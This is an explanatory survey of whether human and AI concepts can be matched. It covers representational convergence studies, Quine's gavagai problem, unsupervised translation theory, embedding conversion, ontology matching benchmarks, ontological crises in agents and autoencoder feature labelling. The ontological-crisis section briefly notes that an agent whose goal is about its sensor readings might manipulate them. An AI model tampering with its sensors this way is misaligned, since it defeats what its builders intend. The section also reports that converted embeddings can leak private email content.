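In 2024, Huh and colleagues proposed the Platonic representation hypothesis, which holds that as models become more capable, their representations converge on a shared statistical model of reality. They gave images to vision models and the matching captions to language models, and found that the representations of more capable models shared more nearest neighbours. *Brain-Language Model Alignment* (2025) extends the idea to people by treating brain activity as another view of the same reality. If the hypothesis were also true of brains, humans and AI systems would have a common reference for translation.

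*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) showed that larger models can get higher similarity scores even when their representations are no more alike. Some measures give unrelated embeddings a positive score, which rises with the number of dimensions in each embedding. Researchers also tend to compare every layer of one model with every layer of another and report only the highest score. Two 40-layer models give 1,600 comparisons, any of which could score high by chance. To correct for both effects, Gröger and colleagues shuffled the captions so that they no longer matched their pictures, and counted only the similarity above what these mismatched pairs produced.

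After this correction, the trend towards similarity across the whole map largely disappeared. The overlap of nearest neighbours remained, but the distances to those neighbours did not converge. For example, a vision model and a language model may both place mugs among the things closest to cups, but differ in how close they place them and in how far they place both from lions. Gröger and colleagues call the weaker claim that models converge on which things are neighbours the Aristotelian representation hypothesis.

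*Back into Plato's Cave* (2026) found that neighbour overlap collapses on larger sets of test items. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) argued that models share the relationships between items but not the distances between them, both locally and across the whole map. Its evidence for the whole map came from minimum spanning trees, each of which is the shortest set of links that connects every item.

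In *From Plato to Aristotle* (October 2026), Shi, Han and colleagues traced much of the conflict to the measures. Among a hundred photographs, a cup's ten nearest neighbours may include any kind of crockery, but among a hundred thousand they will all be nearly identical cups. A larger set with the same number of neighbours therefore tests finer distinctions, and overlap stays roughly stable if the number of neighbours grows with the set. The spanning trees add little evidence because they always include the link from each item to its nearest neighbour, and these links made up about 88% of the links the models shared. Shi and colleagues also found that applying Gröger and colleagues' correction to the best match over all layers can itself remove a trend. When they compared fixed layers instead, similarity across the whole map still rose with the size of the language model. The evidence for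 neighbour overlap is therefore good, but whether the whole map converges is still an open question.

However, models can place the same concepts near each other without sharing a picture of reality. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) compared language models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters and found that untrained ones were more alike (0.864 on a scale from 0 to 1) than trained ones (0.612). Some of the similarity must therefore come from their architecture. Shuffling wouldn't necessarily reveal this, because two untrained networks that receive the same sentences can preserve the same relationships between those sentences. Architecture is a less convincing explanation when one model receives pictures and the other captions. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) adds that alignment scores may partly reflect spurious correlations. Agreement among models is also only indirect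 evidence about people, because many models learn from much the same text and images.

### One row in sixty-seven

A model's ratings can correlate highly with people's even when the two seriously disagree about one thing. Sixty-seven things form 2,211 pairs, and each thing appears in only 66 of them, or 3%. If a model rates the pairs involving one thing at random and matches people exactly on all the others, the correlation is still about 0.97. A robot that made this error about spoiled milk would be dangerous despite its excellent score.

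Ogg and colleagues found a harmless case of this kind. People rated eyes, ears and fingers as similar to most animals, presumably because animals have body parts, but most models did not. The researchers noticed this difference in the individual ratings, as it was not visible in the overall correlations. Anyone who needs a robot to understand a few particular concepts would do better to test those concepts one by one.

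Agreement between people and models on familiar things doesn't guarantee agreement on unfamiliar ones. The woman and her robot could sort every cup on the shelf the same way and still disagree about how to classify the cracked one she keeps pens in. The colour models did best on the patches that people find easiest to name. In *Representational Similarity Alignment of Figurative Language in Humans and Large Language Models* (2026), agreement with people was consistently lower for figurative sentences than for conventional ones. Most tests of object concepts use common nouns such as "lion" and "car", for which models have seen a great many examples.

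## Matching concepts without a dictionary

Most comparisons between people's concepts and a model's start from a list of items that both have seen or read about, so researchers know which of the model's numbers correspond to which of a person's judgments. Without such a list, researchers would have to infer the pairing from how people and the model each use their own terms. W. V. O. Quine argued in *Word and Object* (1960) that no amount of evidence could settle such a pairing.

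### A rabbit runs past

Quine imagines a linguist among people whose language nobody has translated. A rabbit runs past, someone says "gavagai", and the linguist writes down "rabbit". She tests the guess by asking "Gavagai?" on later occasions, and finds that people agree when a rabbit is in view and disagree otherwise. But whenever a rabbit is in view, so are undetached rabbit parts and a brief stage in the life of a rabbit. If "gavagai" meant either of these, people would agree and disagree on the same occasions.

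Pointing can't show whether "gavagai" means "rabbit" or "rabbit part", because anyone who points at a rabbit also points at part of one. The linguist could point at an ear, then at a foot, and ask whether this gavagai is the same as that one. A "yes" seems to favour "rabbit". But she has to ask in the local language, and the phrase she takes to mean "is the same as" might mean "belongs with". An ear belongs with a foot, so "gavagai" could still mean "rabbit part". Quine thought a rival translation could always be kept by changing how other words are translated. He concluded that there is no fact about which translation is right, a stronger claim than that nobody can find out.

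A cup pushed back across the table reveals the error of the robot that reverses left and right, but nothing people say or do would show the linguist that "rabbit part" is a mistranslation of "gavagai". Mutual information can't distinguish "rabbit" from "rabbit part" either. For many purposes this ambiguity is harmless, because someone who asks for a gavagai for dinner gets the same meal under both readings.

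### Charity and simplicity

The philosopher Donald Davidson approached the problem through a principle of charity. What people say depends both on what their words mean and on what they believe. Someone who says "gavagai" at the sight of a rabbit might mean "rabbit", or might mean "hedgehog" and be mistaken. An interpreter who allowed for unlimited error could never rule out any meaning, so Davidson held that she has to assume speakers are mostly consistent and mostly right by her own standards.

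Charity rules out "hedgehog" as a translation, but not "rabbit part", because the speakers are right on that reading too. Davidson accepted that some indeterminacy remains and compared it to the choice between Celsius and Fahrenheit. Charity can also hide mistakes, because an interpreter determined to find a language model right could treat its false statements as true statements about something else.

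Another reply is to prefer the simplest translation. "Rabbit part" requires an unusual reading of "the same as" and further adjustments for counting, whereas "rabbit" requires neither. Quine agreed that a sensible linguist would choose "rabbit" for reasons like this, but denied that its convenience for her shows what the speakers mean. So the reply needs a reason to expect simple translations to be true. The natural abstraction hypothesis would provide one, since it predicts that the linguist and the speakers have roughly the same concepts, which would make "rabbit" more probable but wouldn't rule out "rabbit part".

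### Choosing the most plausible translation

Even when the evidence allows several translations, one can ask how often the best guess will be wrong. In *A Theory of Unsupervised Translation Motivated by Understanding Animal Communication*, Goldwasser, Gruber and colleagues (2022) studied this question for a learner that has many texts in an unknown language but no translated examples. Their motivating case was sperm whale communication. They count a translation as correct if it matches that of an imagined mermaid fluent in both English and whale. Where English lacks the words, as it may for a whale's sonar, she writes "(something about echolocation)". Using her translations as the standard assumes, contrary to Quine, that there is a fact of the matter about which translation is correct.

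The learner starts with a family of candidate translators, Θ. Each candidate f turns any source text x into a text f(x) in the target language. The learner also has a prior, ρ, which gives the plausibility of each possible translation. After seeing m source texts, it picks the candidate with the highest value of

ρ(f(x₁)) × ρ(f(x₂)) × … × ρ(f(xₘ))

This is a maximum-likelihood choice.

A language model can supply the prior, with a prompt that describes the source, because whales presumably don't discuss human topics such as smartphones. GPT-3 assigned a calf nursing from its mother more than 1,000 times the probability of one nursing from its father, so confusing the two words lowers the log-likelihood of that sentence by about 10 bits. Other mistakes only show up later in a passage. Suppose the correct translation mentions a reef and a candidate translation says "ocean basin" instead. This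 doesn't lower the probability of a question about whether anyone has seen Mom, but the whales go on to mention a lot of sea turtles. With "basin" throughout, the whole passage has a probability of about 10⁻²⁵, compared with 10⁻²² for the correct version, presumably because turtles don't live in deep basins.

Both philosophical replies have counterparts here. The prior corresponds to charity, since it favours translations in which speakers say sensible things, and using a small family of candidates corresponds to simplicity.

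### Sharks, salmon and *siarc*

Goldwasser and colleagues illustrate the method with a food chain. In the English texts, sharks eat sharks, sharks eat salmon, salmon eat herring, and herring eat mysidacea (tiny shrimp-like animals). The Welsh texts are *bwytaodd siarc siarc*, *bwytaodd siarc eog* and *bwytaodd eog bennog*. The learner ignores spelling.

*Bwytaodd* appears in every Welsh sentence and "eat" in every English one, so they probably match. *Siarc* appears twice in one sentence, and only "sharks" does that in English, so those should match too. *Eog* is the only other animal that appears with *siarc*, so it should be "salmon", and *bennog*, which appears with *eog*, should be "herring". We can also infer from these matches that Welsh puts the verb first.

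Of the 24 ways to assign the three Welsh animal words to the four English animals, only this one turns every Welsh sentence into a listed English sentence. The prior in Goldwasser and colleagues' model spreads half its probability evenly over the listed sentences and half evenly over all 16 possible ones, so a listed sentence has a probability of 5/32 and an unlisted one 1/32. Swapping salmon and herring would produce "herring eat salmon" and "sharks eat herring". Neither is listed, so this assignment is 25 times less likely than the correct one.

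The method works here because each animal has a different place in the food chain. It would fail for a language with only three sentences: "rock beats scissors", "scissors beat paper" and "paper beats rock". A learner who sees the same pattern in an unknown language can rotate the three words without contradicting anything. Three translations fit perfectly, but two of them mistranslate every sentence, and repeating the sentences wouldn't help the learner tell which is right.

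### An error that more data cannot remove

The general version of the food chain has n items in the target language and r in the source language, with one-way links between them such as "eats". For each possible link in the source, there is a probability α that it copies the target language. Otherwise chance decides whether the link exists. So α measures common ground, with 1 for complete agreement and 0 for none. If each item has d links on average and the learner sees m sentences, then with a probability of at least 99% its error is at most a constant times

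log n / (α²d) + (1/α) √(r log n / m)

The second term is the error from having seen too few sentences. It shrinks slowly as m grows, since halving it takes four times as many sentences. It is larger when there are more words to place (r) or less common ground.

The first term doesn't contain m, so no amount of data removes it. It allows for ambiguities like rock, paper and scissors, where the patterns fit more than one translation. More links per item make such coincidences rarer, which is why d is in the denominator. Richer languages therefore need less common ground, which is the paper's main lesson. Because α is squared, a language with four times as many links per item can have half as much common ground and still have the same first term.

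The formula is more useful for such comparisons than for predicting an error rate. With the constants from the full theorem, the best it can guarantee for two languages of 10,000 items each that agree on nearly every link is an error of at most about 40%, even with unlimited data. If α is 0.5, the limit is above 100% and guarantees nothing. Actual errors may be much lower, because the proof has to cover every candidate at once.

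### Ruling out nonsense

The paper's other model has no links or words, only whole texts. Some texts, such as "I died 3 times tomorrow", are nonsense in any language. Here α is the fraction of texts that are nonsense in both languages. The learner rejects any candidate that turns a real source text into nonsense.

Suppose α is 0.1. A wrong translation lands on nonsense about one time in ten, so a candidate that has mistranslated 44 different texts has only about a 1% chance of having escaped detection. The more candidates there are, the more texts the learner needs to eliminate all the bad ones. With |Θ| candidates and |T| possible source texts, the error is at most a constant times

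ln |Θ| / (α min(m, |T|))

The numerator grows with the number of bits needed to single out one translator from the family, so a simpler family makes it smaller. The denominator is the number of useful texts multiplied by the chance that a wrong translation can be recognized as wrong. The number of useful texts is the smaller of m and |T|, because a language with few possible texts soon provides no new evidence.

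With the theorem's constants, learning a translator that takes 1,000 bits to specify requires about 4.2 million texts to guarantee an error of at most 1% when α is 0.1. The language must also have at least 67 million possible texts. A learner with correct translations to study would catch each mistake at once, so its error would shrink in proportion to ln |Θ| / m. Learning without a dictionary therefore takes roughly 1/α times as much data, as long as the language is rich enough. Goldwasser and colleagues also prove that, for some families of translators, no method can improve on the formula by more than a constant factor.

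They tested both models on artificial languages. For the food-chain model, they translated from 9 items to 10, with about 5 links per item, and varied the common ground and the number of sentences. In another test of this model, the learner received every source sentence, and larger source languages were easier to translate accurately. For the nonsense model, they used 100,000 source texts and tracked the average error of the candidates that the learner hadn't yet rejected. The results supported the theorems, but the languages came from the same random processes that the theorems assume, so the tests aren't evidence that whales or any other speakers use languages of this kind.

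### What the theorems take for granted

The true translator has to be lossless, meaning no two source texts have the same translation. The robot's five kinds of milk and the woman's two smells violate this condition. The paper sketches an extension to lossy translation, but the error bounds above don't cover it.

The true translator must also be among the candidates that the learner searches. In the food-chain model, every candidate gives each source word one fixed counterpart. If *eog* meant salmon in some sentences and trout in others, the true translator wouldn't be among the candidates, and the learner would settle on a wrong one.

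Finally, the prior must never assign zero probability to a correct translation. In the nonsense model, one true statement to which the prior assigns zero probability is enough to make the learner reject the right translator. This is the drawback of charity again, and it would matter most for a speaker who knows things the interpreter doesn't.

The theorems don't address how long it would take to find the best candidate, which might be far too long in practice. Fluent output also doesn't prove that a translation is correct. Goldwasser and colleagues mention two beings who talk through a faulty translator and both find the conversation natural. In the rock-paper-scissors language, such a conversation could continue indefinitely.

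### Converting one encoder's embeddings into another's

Researchers have since matched real neural networks in a similar way. The idea goes back to work on word embeddings. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) describes how Lample and others aligned the words of two languages without a dictionary, even for languages as different as English and Finnish.

Jha, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings*, did this for text encoders, networks that turn a whole passage into an embedding. Two encoders usually give the same passage unrelated embeddings. Their method, vec2vec, learns to convert one encoder's embeddings into the other's by training on a million passages embedded by the first and a million different passages embedded by the second.

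One adapter maps each embedding into a shared space, and another maps it from there into the space of either encoder. During training, a separate network learns to distinguish converted embeddings from genuine ones, while the converter learns to produce embeddings that the network misclassifies as genuine. This alone isn't enough, because the converter could map the embedding of every passage about law to a realistic embedding of a passage about cooking. The researchers therefore added other goals. An embedding converted to the other space and back should return to its starting point, and passages that were close together should stay close. When they dropped either of these goals for one pair of encoders, accuracy fell from 91% to zero.

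Accuracy here is how often a converted embedding was closer to the right passage's embedding than to any of 8,191 others. For encoders built on different base networks, vec2vec scored between 82% and 100%. Leaving the embeddings unchanged scored about zero, and so did optimal transport, although it had access to the embeddings it was supposed to match. For encoders built on the same base network, unchanged embeddings scored 99% to 100%. Those pairs barely needed translating, so the evidence for vec2vec comes from the pairs with different base networks.

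The converted embeddings also kept some of the content of the original texts. The researchers reconstructed text from embeddings of company emails, and in up to 80% of cases it revealed something about the original, as judged by GPT-4o. This is a privacy risk for anyone who stores embeddings on the assumption that outsiders can't read them.

### Failed runs and a simpler method

Training vec2vec is unreliable. In a test with encoders from different base networks, only 3 of 15 runs reached 80% accuracy in the time allowed, and the main results come from the best of several runs. In *Shared Geometry As A Rosetta Stone*, Schnaus, Dagès and colleagues (2026) averaged over runs instead and found that vec2vec performed at or near chance on five of ten pairs. They point out that without matched examples, there is no way to tell which run worked. Anyone using vec2vec to read an unknown system would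 have the same problem.

Accuracy also fell on unfamiliar material. Jha and colleagues trained vec2vec on Wikipedia passages. When they tested it on medical records, its accuracy ranged from 1% to 60% for encoders with different base networks. Conversions to or from CLIP, which was trained on images as well as text, were between 0% and 72% accurate. For one pair of encoders, accuracy was still 81% when one side's data was cut to 50,000 embeddings, but only 1% when it was cut to 10,000.

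Dar (2025), in *mini-vec2vec*, replaced all this training with what is essentially a rotation. The method sorts each encoder's embeddings into about 20 clusters and compares the clusters by how similar they are to one another. Suppose the first encoder has clusters for cooking, sport and law, with these similarities:

| First encoder | Similarity | Second encoder |
|---|---|---|
| Cooking and sport | 0.5 | Q and R |
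| Sport and law | 0.3 | P and Q |
| Cooking and law | 0.1 | P and R |

Sport is in both of the two most similar pairs, and so is Q, so they match. Cooking must then be R and law P. If all three similarities were equal, any of the six pairings would fit. Real similarities never agree exactly, so Dar's method searches for the pairing with the best overall fit and repeats the process 30 times with new clusters. It then describes each passage by its similarity to the matched clusters, pairs it with the average of its nearest neighbours on the other side, and finds the rotation that best fits these pairs. Further rounds of matching refine the result.

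With only 60,000 passages in total, this method reached 96% to 100% accuracy in under ten minutes on an ordinary processor, while vec2vec took one to seven days on a graphics processor. In the rare failures, accuracy fell only to about 90%. However, the method assumes that both sets of passages come from the same source, so that the same topics form clusters on both sides.

### From encoders to people

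The success of these methods shows that the encoders arrange English passages in much the same pattern, and that the pattern is irregular enough to identify most passages. However, the encoders had learned from similar human writing and were tested on passages from the same collection, so an AI system with different sensors and experience might not fit the pattern as well.

Matching is much coarser between images and text. Schnaus and colleagues used a refined version of Dar's approach to match image models with language models that had not been trained on pictures paired with captions. For the average pair of models, about 15% of the wrong captions were closer to a picture than the right one. Among 40,504 captions, the right one would therefore rank roughly 6,200th. CLIP, which was trained on 400 million captioned images, would rank it about 25th. The match still captured broad categories,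 such as whether a picture shows food or an animal. The method worked better for models with more similar geometry, but the usual measures of that similarity require matched examples, so someone who has none can't reliably predict whether it will work.

We don't have embeddings of a person's concepts, and the nearest substitute comes from brain scans. Marcos-Manchón, Jha and Fuentemilla (2026), in *Platonic Representations in the Human Brain*, derived embeddings from the brain activity of eight people looking at photographs. They then matched one person's embeddings with another's by Dar's method, without using any photograph that both had seen. On 515 new photographs, the correct match ranked first 78% of the time, compared with 0.2% by chance. This suggests that people's visual responses share a geometry, though the researchers used the same encoder design for everyone, which may have contributed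 to the result. The study also covers only responses to images, and a concept like "the good cup" involves more than what people see.

Matching a brain with an AI model is harder. Even after training on thousands of matched examples, the best of four models put the right photograph first only 51% of the time. Schnaus and colleagues tried to match a language model with recordings of brain activity for words, without any matched examples, and did no better than chance. They tested only 149 words, so their result doesn't rule out success with more or cleaner data.

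A few matched examples help a great deal. In one test with images and captions, Schnaus and colleagues' method equaled or beat five of seven other methods using only 20 matched pairs, while the others had 1,000 each. People and language models already share a language, so they have far more than 20 examples in common and, for ordinary words, don't have to start from nothing as Quine's linguist does. But even a perfect match between embeddings would leave Quine's question open, because it would look the same whether the people who wrote the training text had meant rabbits or undetached rabbit parts.

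## Mapping one written ontology onto another

Matching embeddings is hard because nobody has written down what the numbers stand for. A written ontology names concepts and states the relationships between them in a formal language. Organisations use them so that their software can exchange records.

A small medical ontology might have four classes, or kinds of thing: pneumonia, lung disease, lung and heart. Relations connect the classes, as in "pneumonia is a kind of lung disease". Axioms are statements that must always hold, such as "every lung disease is located in a lung" or "nothing is both a lung and a heart". From these, a program called a reasoner can work out that pneumonia is located in a lung, even though the ontology doesn't state it.

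People need meaningful names for the classes in an ontology, even though a reasoner doesn't. Talisman's *Language is the Bridge* gives the example of a class called only "c_47291", which a doctor can't recognize as the condition she has just diagnosed. Names also vary from person to person. Talisman cites a 1987 study in which two people chose the same word for a familiar object only 7% to 18% of the time. If one hospital writes "renal failure" and another writes "kidney injury", someone has to find out whether they mean the same condition.

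### From two ontologies to a list of matches

Ontology matching is the search for corresponding classes in two written ontologies. Suppose a research database has the classes "pulmonary disorder" and "lung inflammation". A matcher first collects candidate pairs. *By Their Fruits You Will Know Them* (2026) lists the evidence it can use: the names of the classes, their places in the hierarchy, the individual cases filed under them, and the axioms. Some matchers also compare embeddings of the names, which can link "lung" with "pulmonary" although the words look nothing alike.

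The matcher then gives each pair a relation and a confidence between 0 and 1. For example, it might mark "lung disease" as equivalent to "pulmonary disorder" (0.95) and "pneumonia" as narrower than "lung inflammation" (0.8), because allergies can also inflame the lungs.

Some matches conflict with the axioms. Suppose the hospital lists "cold" as a disease, while the database lists "cold" as a type of weather and has an axiom that nothing is both weather and a disease. If the matcher equates the two colds, and also the two classes called "disease", a cold would have to be both weather and a disease, so no patient could have one. A matcher that repairs conflicts drops the less certain match, in this case the one between the two colds. It outputs a list of the remaining correspondences and leaves both ontologies unchanged.

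### Scoring a matcher

The Ontology Alignment Evaluation Initiative (OAEI) has compared matchers on shared tasks since 2004. One long-running task is to match 2,744 classes of mouse anatomy with 3,304 classes of human anatomy. A hand-checked reference list contains 1,516 of the roughly 9 million possible pairs. According to OAEI's *Anatomy* (2026), many of these 1,516 are trivial to find by comparing names, but others take careful analysis and sometimes medical knowledge.

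Precision is the share of a matcher's proposed pairs that are on the reference list, and recall is the share of the reference list that the matcher found. F1 combines them:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

In 2025, the best system on this task, Matcha, proposed 1,485 pairs, of which about 1,412 were correct and 73 were wrong. It missed about 104 of the 1,516 correct pairs. Its precision was 0.951 (1,412/1,485), its recall was 0.931 (1,412/1,516), and its F1 was 0.941.

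A program that matches only identical names already gets an F1 of 0.766, with a precision of 0.997 and a recall of 0.622. The organisers therefore also report recall excluding these easy pairs, which was 0.82 for Matcha.

How a matcher chooses among candidates can matter more than how it scores them. *Open Ontologies* (2026) describes a matcher whose F1 on the anatomy task rose from 0.182 to 0.832 when it gave each class at most one partner and chose pairs so that no two classes scored higher with each other than with their assigned partners. Changing the weights on each kind of evidence moved F1 by less than 0.004. But structural evidence was mostly absent in this test, so the weights may matter more for richer ontologies.

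### Results from 2025

*Results of the Ontology Alignment Evaluation Initiative 2025* (Abd Nikooie Pour, Blomqvist and colleagues, 2025) gives the latest full results, covering 20 systems and 12 groups of tasks, called tracks. Anatomy was one of the easier tracks. On ontologies about organising conferences, the best system had an F1 of 0.65, while a simple comparison of spellings scored 0.56. The best F1 was 0.44 when the conference ontologies were in different languages. Abd Nikooie Pour and colleagues write that existing methods for matching classes have reached a "performance plateau".

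A system can score well and still produce logically inconsistent matches. Matcha's matches conflicted with the axioms in 9 of the 21 conference tasks, while LogMap, a long-established system that repairs such conflicts, produced none.

Matchers do much worse when the two sides divide the world at different levels of detail, as the robot and the woman do with milk. In a new track in 2025, matchers had to find broader, narrower and overlapping classes as well as equivalent ones. For one pair of industrial product catalogues, the reference list had 255 equivalences and 17,738 overlaps. Even with credit for partly correct answers, the best system's average F1 on such catalogues was below 0.13.

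Matching systems also struggle when a concept in one ontology can only be expressed by combining several concepts from the other. For example, "accepted paper" in one conference ontology might correspond to "paper that has a decision, where the decision is an acceptance" in another. Matcha, the only system to attempt this task on the original conference ontologies, got none of these combinations right.

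Another track showed how much LogMap depends on names. The track's records each link a drug, a gene variant and an effect on patients, but have no names of their own. LogMap could match the records only when the organisers added names, and its answers then stayed the same even when the records were linked to different drugs and genes. Matcha could match two unnamed records in a small test, but ran out of memory on the real tasks.

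### What language models add

A language model can supply some of the missing background knowledge. In *Large Language Models as Oracles for Ontology Alignment* (Lushnei, Shumskyi and colleagues, 2025), LogMap used a language model only for pairs whose match was uncertain. The prompt gave the two names, any synonyms and a broader class for each. For example, the model had to judge whether "alveolus epithelium", a kind of lung epithelium, means the same as "Alveolar_Epithelium", a kind of epithelium.

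In the anatomy task, LogMap marked 259 pairs as uncertain, of which 165 were correct. On its own, it accepted all of them. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash accepted about 157 of the correct pairs and rejected about 70 of the 94 wrong ones. This raised LogMap's precision from 0.915 to 0.963, while recall fell from 0.848 to 0.842. Over nine medical tasks, average F1 rose only from 0.737 to 0.749, partly because the model can't recover matches that are not among LogMap's candidates. All the experiments cost less than $50 in total.

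Giving language models a larger role has had mixed results. *Agent-OM Results for OAEI 2025* (Qiang, Wang and Taylor, 2025) covers a system that uses language models throughout and was entered in eight tracks. Agent-OM came second in anatomy with an F1 of 0.92, but scored 0.21 on a task about cancer terms, where LogMap with a language model scored 0.78. *LLM Driven Justified Ontology Alignment* (2026) found that models suggest good candidates when names are similar, but are weaker at telling related meanings apart, choosing the right relation and using an ontology's structure. *By Their Fruits* describes a 2024 study by Macilenti and colleagues in which a prompting method that worked on OAEI tasks lost most of its accuracy on a larger, unpublished set and failed on pairs in which one term was broader than the other.

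The drop on unpublished material may mean that models had seen the public answers in training. Lushnei and colleagues tested this by giving a model only the classes' identification codes, and its answers were close to chance. The model therefore probably had not memorised the answers as pairs of codes, but it could still have memorised them as pairs of names. Most of the models in the study were small and are now old, so current ones may well do better.

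### What human reviewers add

OAEI's interactive track measures what a reviewer could contribute, although the reviewer is a program that consults the reference list and makes errors at a chosen rate. Two matchers took part in 2025, with these F1 scores:

| Simulated reviewer | ALIN, anatomy | LogMap, anatomy | ALIN, conference | LogMap, conference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.913 | 0.880 | 0.665 | 0.686 |
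| Never wrong | 0.932 | 0.912 | 0.790 | 0.723 |
| Wrong 10% of the time | 0.909 | 0.893 | 0.708 | 0.700 |
| Wrong 20% of the time | 0.887 | 0.881 | 0.635 | 0.683 |
| Wrong 30% of the time | 0.865 | 0.873 | 0.574 | 0.680 |

A perfect reviewer always helps, but on three of the four tests a reviewer who is wrong 20% of the time does no good or does harm, because most of the pairs a matcher asks about can be wrong. In the conference task, ALIN submitted 535 pairs to a reviewer with this error rate, and only about 65 were correct. The reviewer approved about 52 of the correct pairs but also about 94 of the 470 incorrect ones, so nearly two thirds of the approvals were mistakes. Real experts don't make errors evenly at random, so these figures are only a rough guide to what they would contribute.

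The reference list may be wrong or incomplete. In *Crowd-OM*, Qiang, Wang and Taylor (2026) note that matchers based on language models often propose pairs missing from the list, and the scoring counts these as errors even if they are right. They also argue that matching has no permanent right answers. For example, "NCI" usually means the National Cancer Institute, but to Australian researchers it is more likely to mean the National Computational Infrastructure.

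The system asks many people to judge the disputed pairs and gives more weight to those who do well on test questions. It adds up the test scores of everyone who says yes to a pair and divides by the number of people who judged it. A pair normally needs more than 50% to pass. Because the formula divides by the number of people, novices can outvote experts whose combined scores are higher. If two experts who score 0.9 say yes and three novices who score 0.3 say no, the result is 1.8/5, or 36%, and the pair fails. Dividing by the total of all five test scores would give 1.8/2.7, or 67%, and the pair would pass. The evaluation used simulated people and assumed that non-experts are wrong more often than right, so it isn't strong evidence about real crowds.

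### When a goal has to be carried over

Two databases can exchange records once they have a list of correspondences. An agent that replaces its own ontology has an additional problem, because its goal may refer to things that the new ontology doesn't contain. de Blanc (2011), in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, calls this an ontological crisis. In one example, an agent that knows classical physics aims to keep a region at a certain temperature, which it defines by the movement of atoms. It then adopts a quantum model, which may not include atoms.

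An agent could avoid the crisis if its goal were about its sensor readings, since the set of possible readings stays the same. De Blanc rejects this because people who build an agent care about its effects on the world. Sensor readings are only a proxy for those effects, and the agent might manipulate them.

De Blanc instead looks for a map, φ, from the new model's states to the old model's. If U gives the value of each old state, then U(φ(s)) gives the value of a new state s. The map can be uncertain, in which case the value of s is an average of the values of the old states it might correspond to.

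To find φ, the method also needs a second map, from old states to new ones. One can translate a state from the new model into the old one, predict there what an action would do, and translate the result back. If both maps are good, the answer should be close to what the new model predicts directly, and the same should hold in the other direction. The two models should also predict the same sensor readings. A program adjusts both maps to make the total mismatch, measured by relative entropy, as small as it can. The method doesn't use the names of the states. Like the matching of embeddings without a dictionary, it relies entirely on structure.

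In de Blanc's test case, an agent believes it is in a corridor with four positions and wants to stand at the right end. It can move left or right, and can sense whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. It then learns that there are five positions. The best map from ten runs was:

| New position | Matching old position |
|---|---|
| 1 (left end) | 1 (left end) |
| 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 2 or 3, about equally likely |
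| 4 | 3 |
| 5 (right end) | 4 (right end) |

The translated goal gives the new right end a value of 1 and every other position 0, as it should. The map also works for other goals. If the agent had valued the four old positions at 0, 1, 2 and 3, the five new ones would be worth 0, 1, about 1.5, 2 and 3.

De Blanc calls the method ad hoc and intends it only as a starting point. It works only for two models that have finitely many states and share the same sensors and actions, and it isn't practical for large models. Even in the corridor example, the search sometimes ended with a worse map.

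A more basic limit is that the map preserves predictions but may not preserve the goal's purpose. Suppose a robot's old model distinguishes only milk that smells fine from milk that smells sour, and its goal is to serve the first. It then learns that some milk is contaminated but still smells fine. The closest state in the old model is "smells fine", so the translated goal gives contaminated milk the same value as good milk. The robot has translated its old goal faithfully, but the woman it serves wanted milk that was safe to drink. Neither model includes this requirement, so someone has to ask her.

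### A meeting point between two ontologies

A 2026 workshop paper, *Constituting What Counts*, would give people a permanent role in such decisions. It argues that humans and AI systems each build a picture of the world from their own situation, and that these pictures don't automatically agree. On this view, trust in an AI system depends on a meeting point where the two pictures can interact, not on whether the system has learned the right ontology. The interaction is meant to ensure that the system's reasoning "remains answerable to what the human cares about".

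The proposal divides the work using two categories from DOLCE, a written ontology of very general concepts. As *DOLCE* (2023) explains, endurants exist in time by taking part in perdurants, which are things that happen. A cup is an endurant, and washing it is a perdurant. People would decide which endurants count, and machines would infer the perdurants involving them. The woman would tell the robot to keep track of "the good cup", and the robot would work out that a guest has used it or that someone has put it in the dishwasher. The paper justifies this division by who is accountable and who is in the situation, and doesn't claim that machines can't identify things themselves.

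This approach is similar to ontology matching, which also keeps the two ontologies separate. It even includes a small matching problem, since the robot must still match what its camera sees to the woman's "good cup". The main difference is who decides whether a match is correct. OAEI scores a match against a fixed list, which suits mouse and human anatomy, where experts can mostly agree. For the good cup, the only reference is what the woman says.

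The division between things and events is harder to defend. The contaminated milk is a thing (an endurant) that the robot can detect and the woman can't, so the robot needs a way to propose new things for her to accept or reject. Some events depend on human judgment as much as objects do. If a guest leaves with the good cup, whether the guest borrowed or stole it depends on what the woman agreed to, and the robot can't infer that from the cup's movement.

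## Putting an AI's internal concepts into human words

Before a robot can propose a new category, such as milk that smells fine but is contaminated, someone has to put the concept in its activations into words. Much of interpretability, the study of what goes on inside neural networks, consists of translating activations into descriptions that people can read. Producing a description is now fairly easy, and the main difficulty is checking whether it is right.

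### Labels for recurring features

A sparse autoencoder is a network that breaks activations into recurring parts called features. It learns a large dictionary of directions and rebuilds each activation as a sum of a few of them. It might rebuild the activation for a hot red cup as 4 times direction 17 plus 2 times direction 902. *The Rate-Distortion-Polysemanticity Tradeoff in SAEs* (2026) treats this as a coding problem, where using fewer features lowers the rate and the rebuilding error is the distortion. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) extracted up to 34 million features from Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet.

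The directions have no labels at first. To label one, a language model reads the texts in which that direction is most active. If those texts are about kettles, radiators and fresh toast, the model might propose "hot things". Another model then gets the label and some new texts, and predicts where the direction will be active. The better its predictions, the higher the label's score.

These scores depend heavily on how researchers set up the test. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (van der Ben, Roch and colleagues, 2026) varied the source of the texts, the random choice of examples, the labelling model and the wording of the label. For all four scoring methods, these choices together explained more of the variation in scores than the type of autoencoder did. With one method, the random choice of examples alone explained 59% of the variation in a small model, while the type of autoencoder explained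 less than 7%. Average scores were fairly stable, but the ten best-scoring features from two random draws of examples often overlapped no more than chance would predict.

A label can also fit a feature without identifying it. *Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability* (McCann, 2026) examined labels that researchers wrote by hand for 722 features in two small models. The features shared only 235 different labels, and 101 features had the label "plural nouns". Picking out one of 722 features takes 9.5 bits of information. The labels supplied 6.65 bits on average, which leaves as much uncertainty as a choice between about seven equally likely features.

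Some of this ambiguity is harmless, because a researcher usually knows which part of the network a feature comes from. Telling the 101 plural-noun features apart takes 6.7 bits. They are in 18 places, so knowing the place supplies at most log₂ 18, or 4.2, of those bits and leaves at least 2.5 missing. Larger dictionaries need longer labels. Identifying one of 34 million features takes 25 bits, while a three-word label of 15 characters carries roughly 15 bits, at 1 bit per character.

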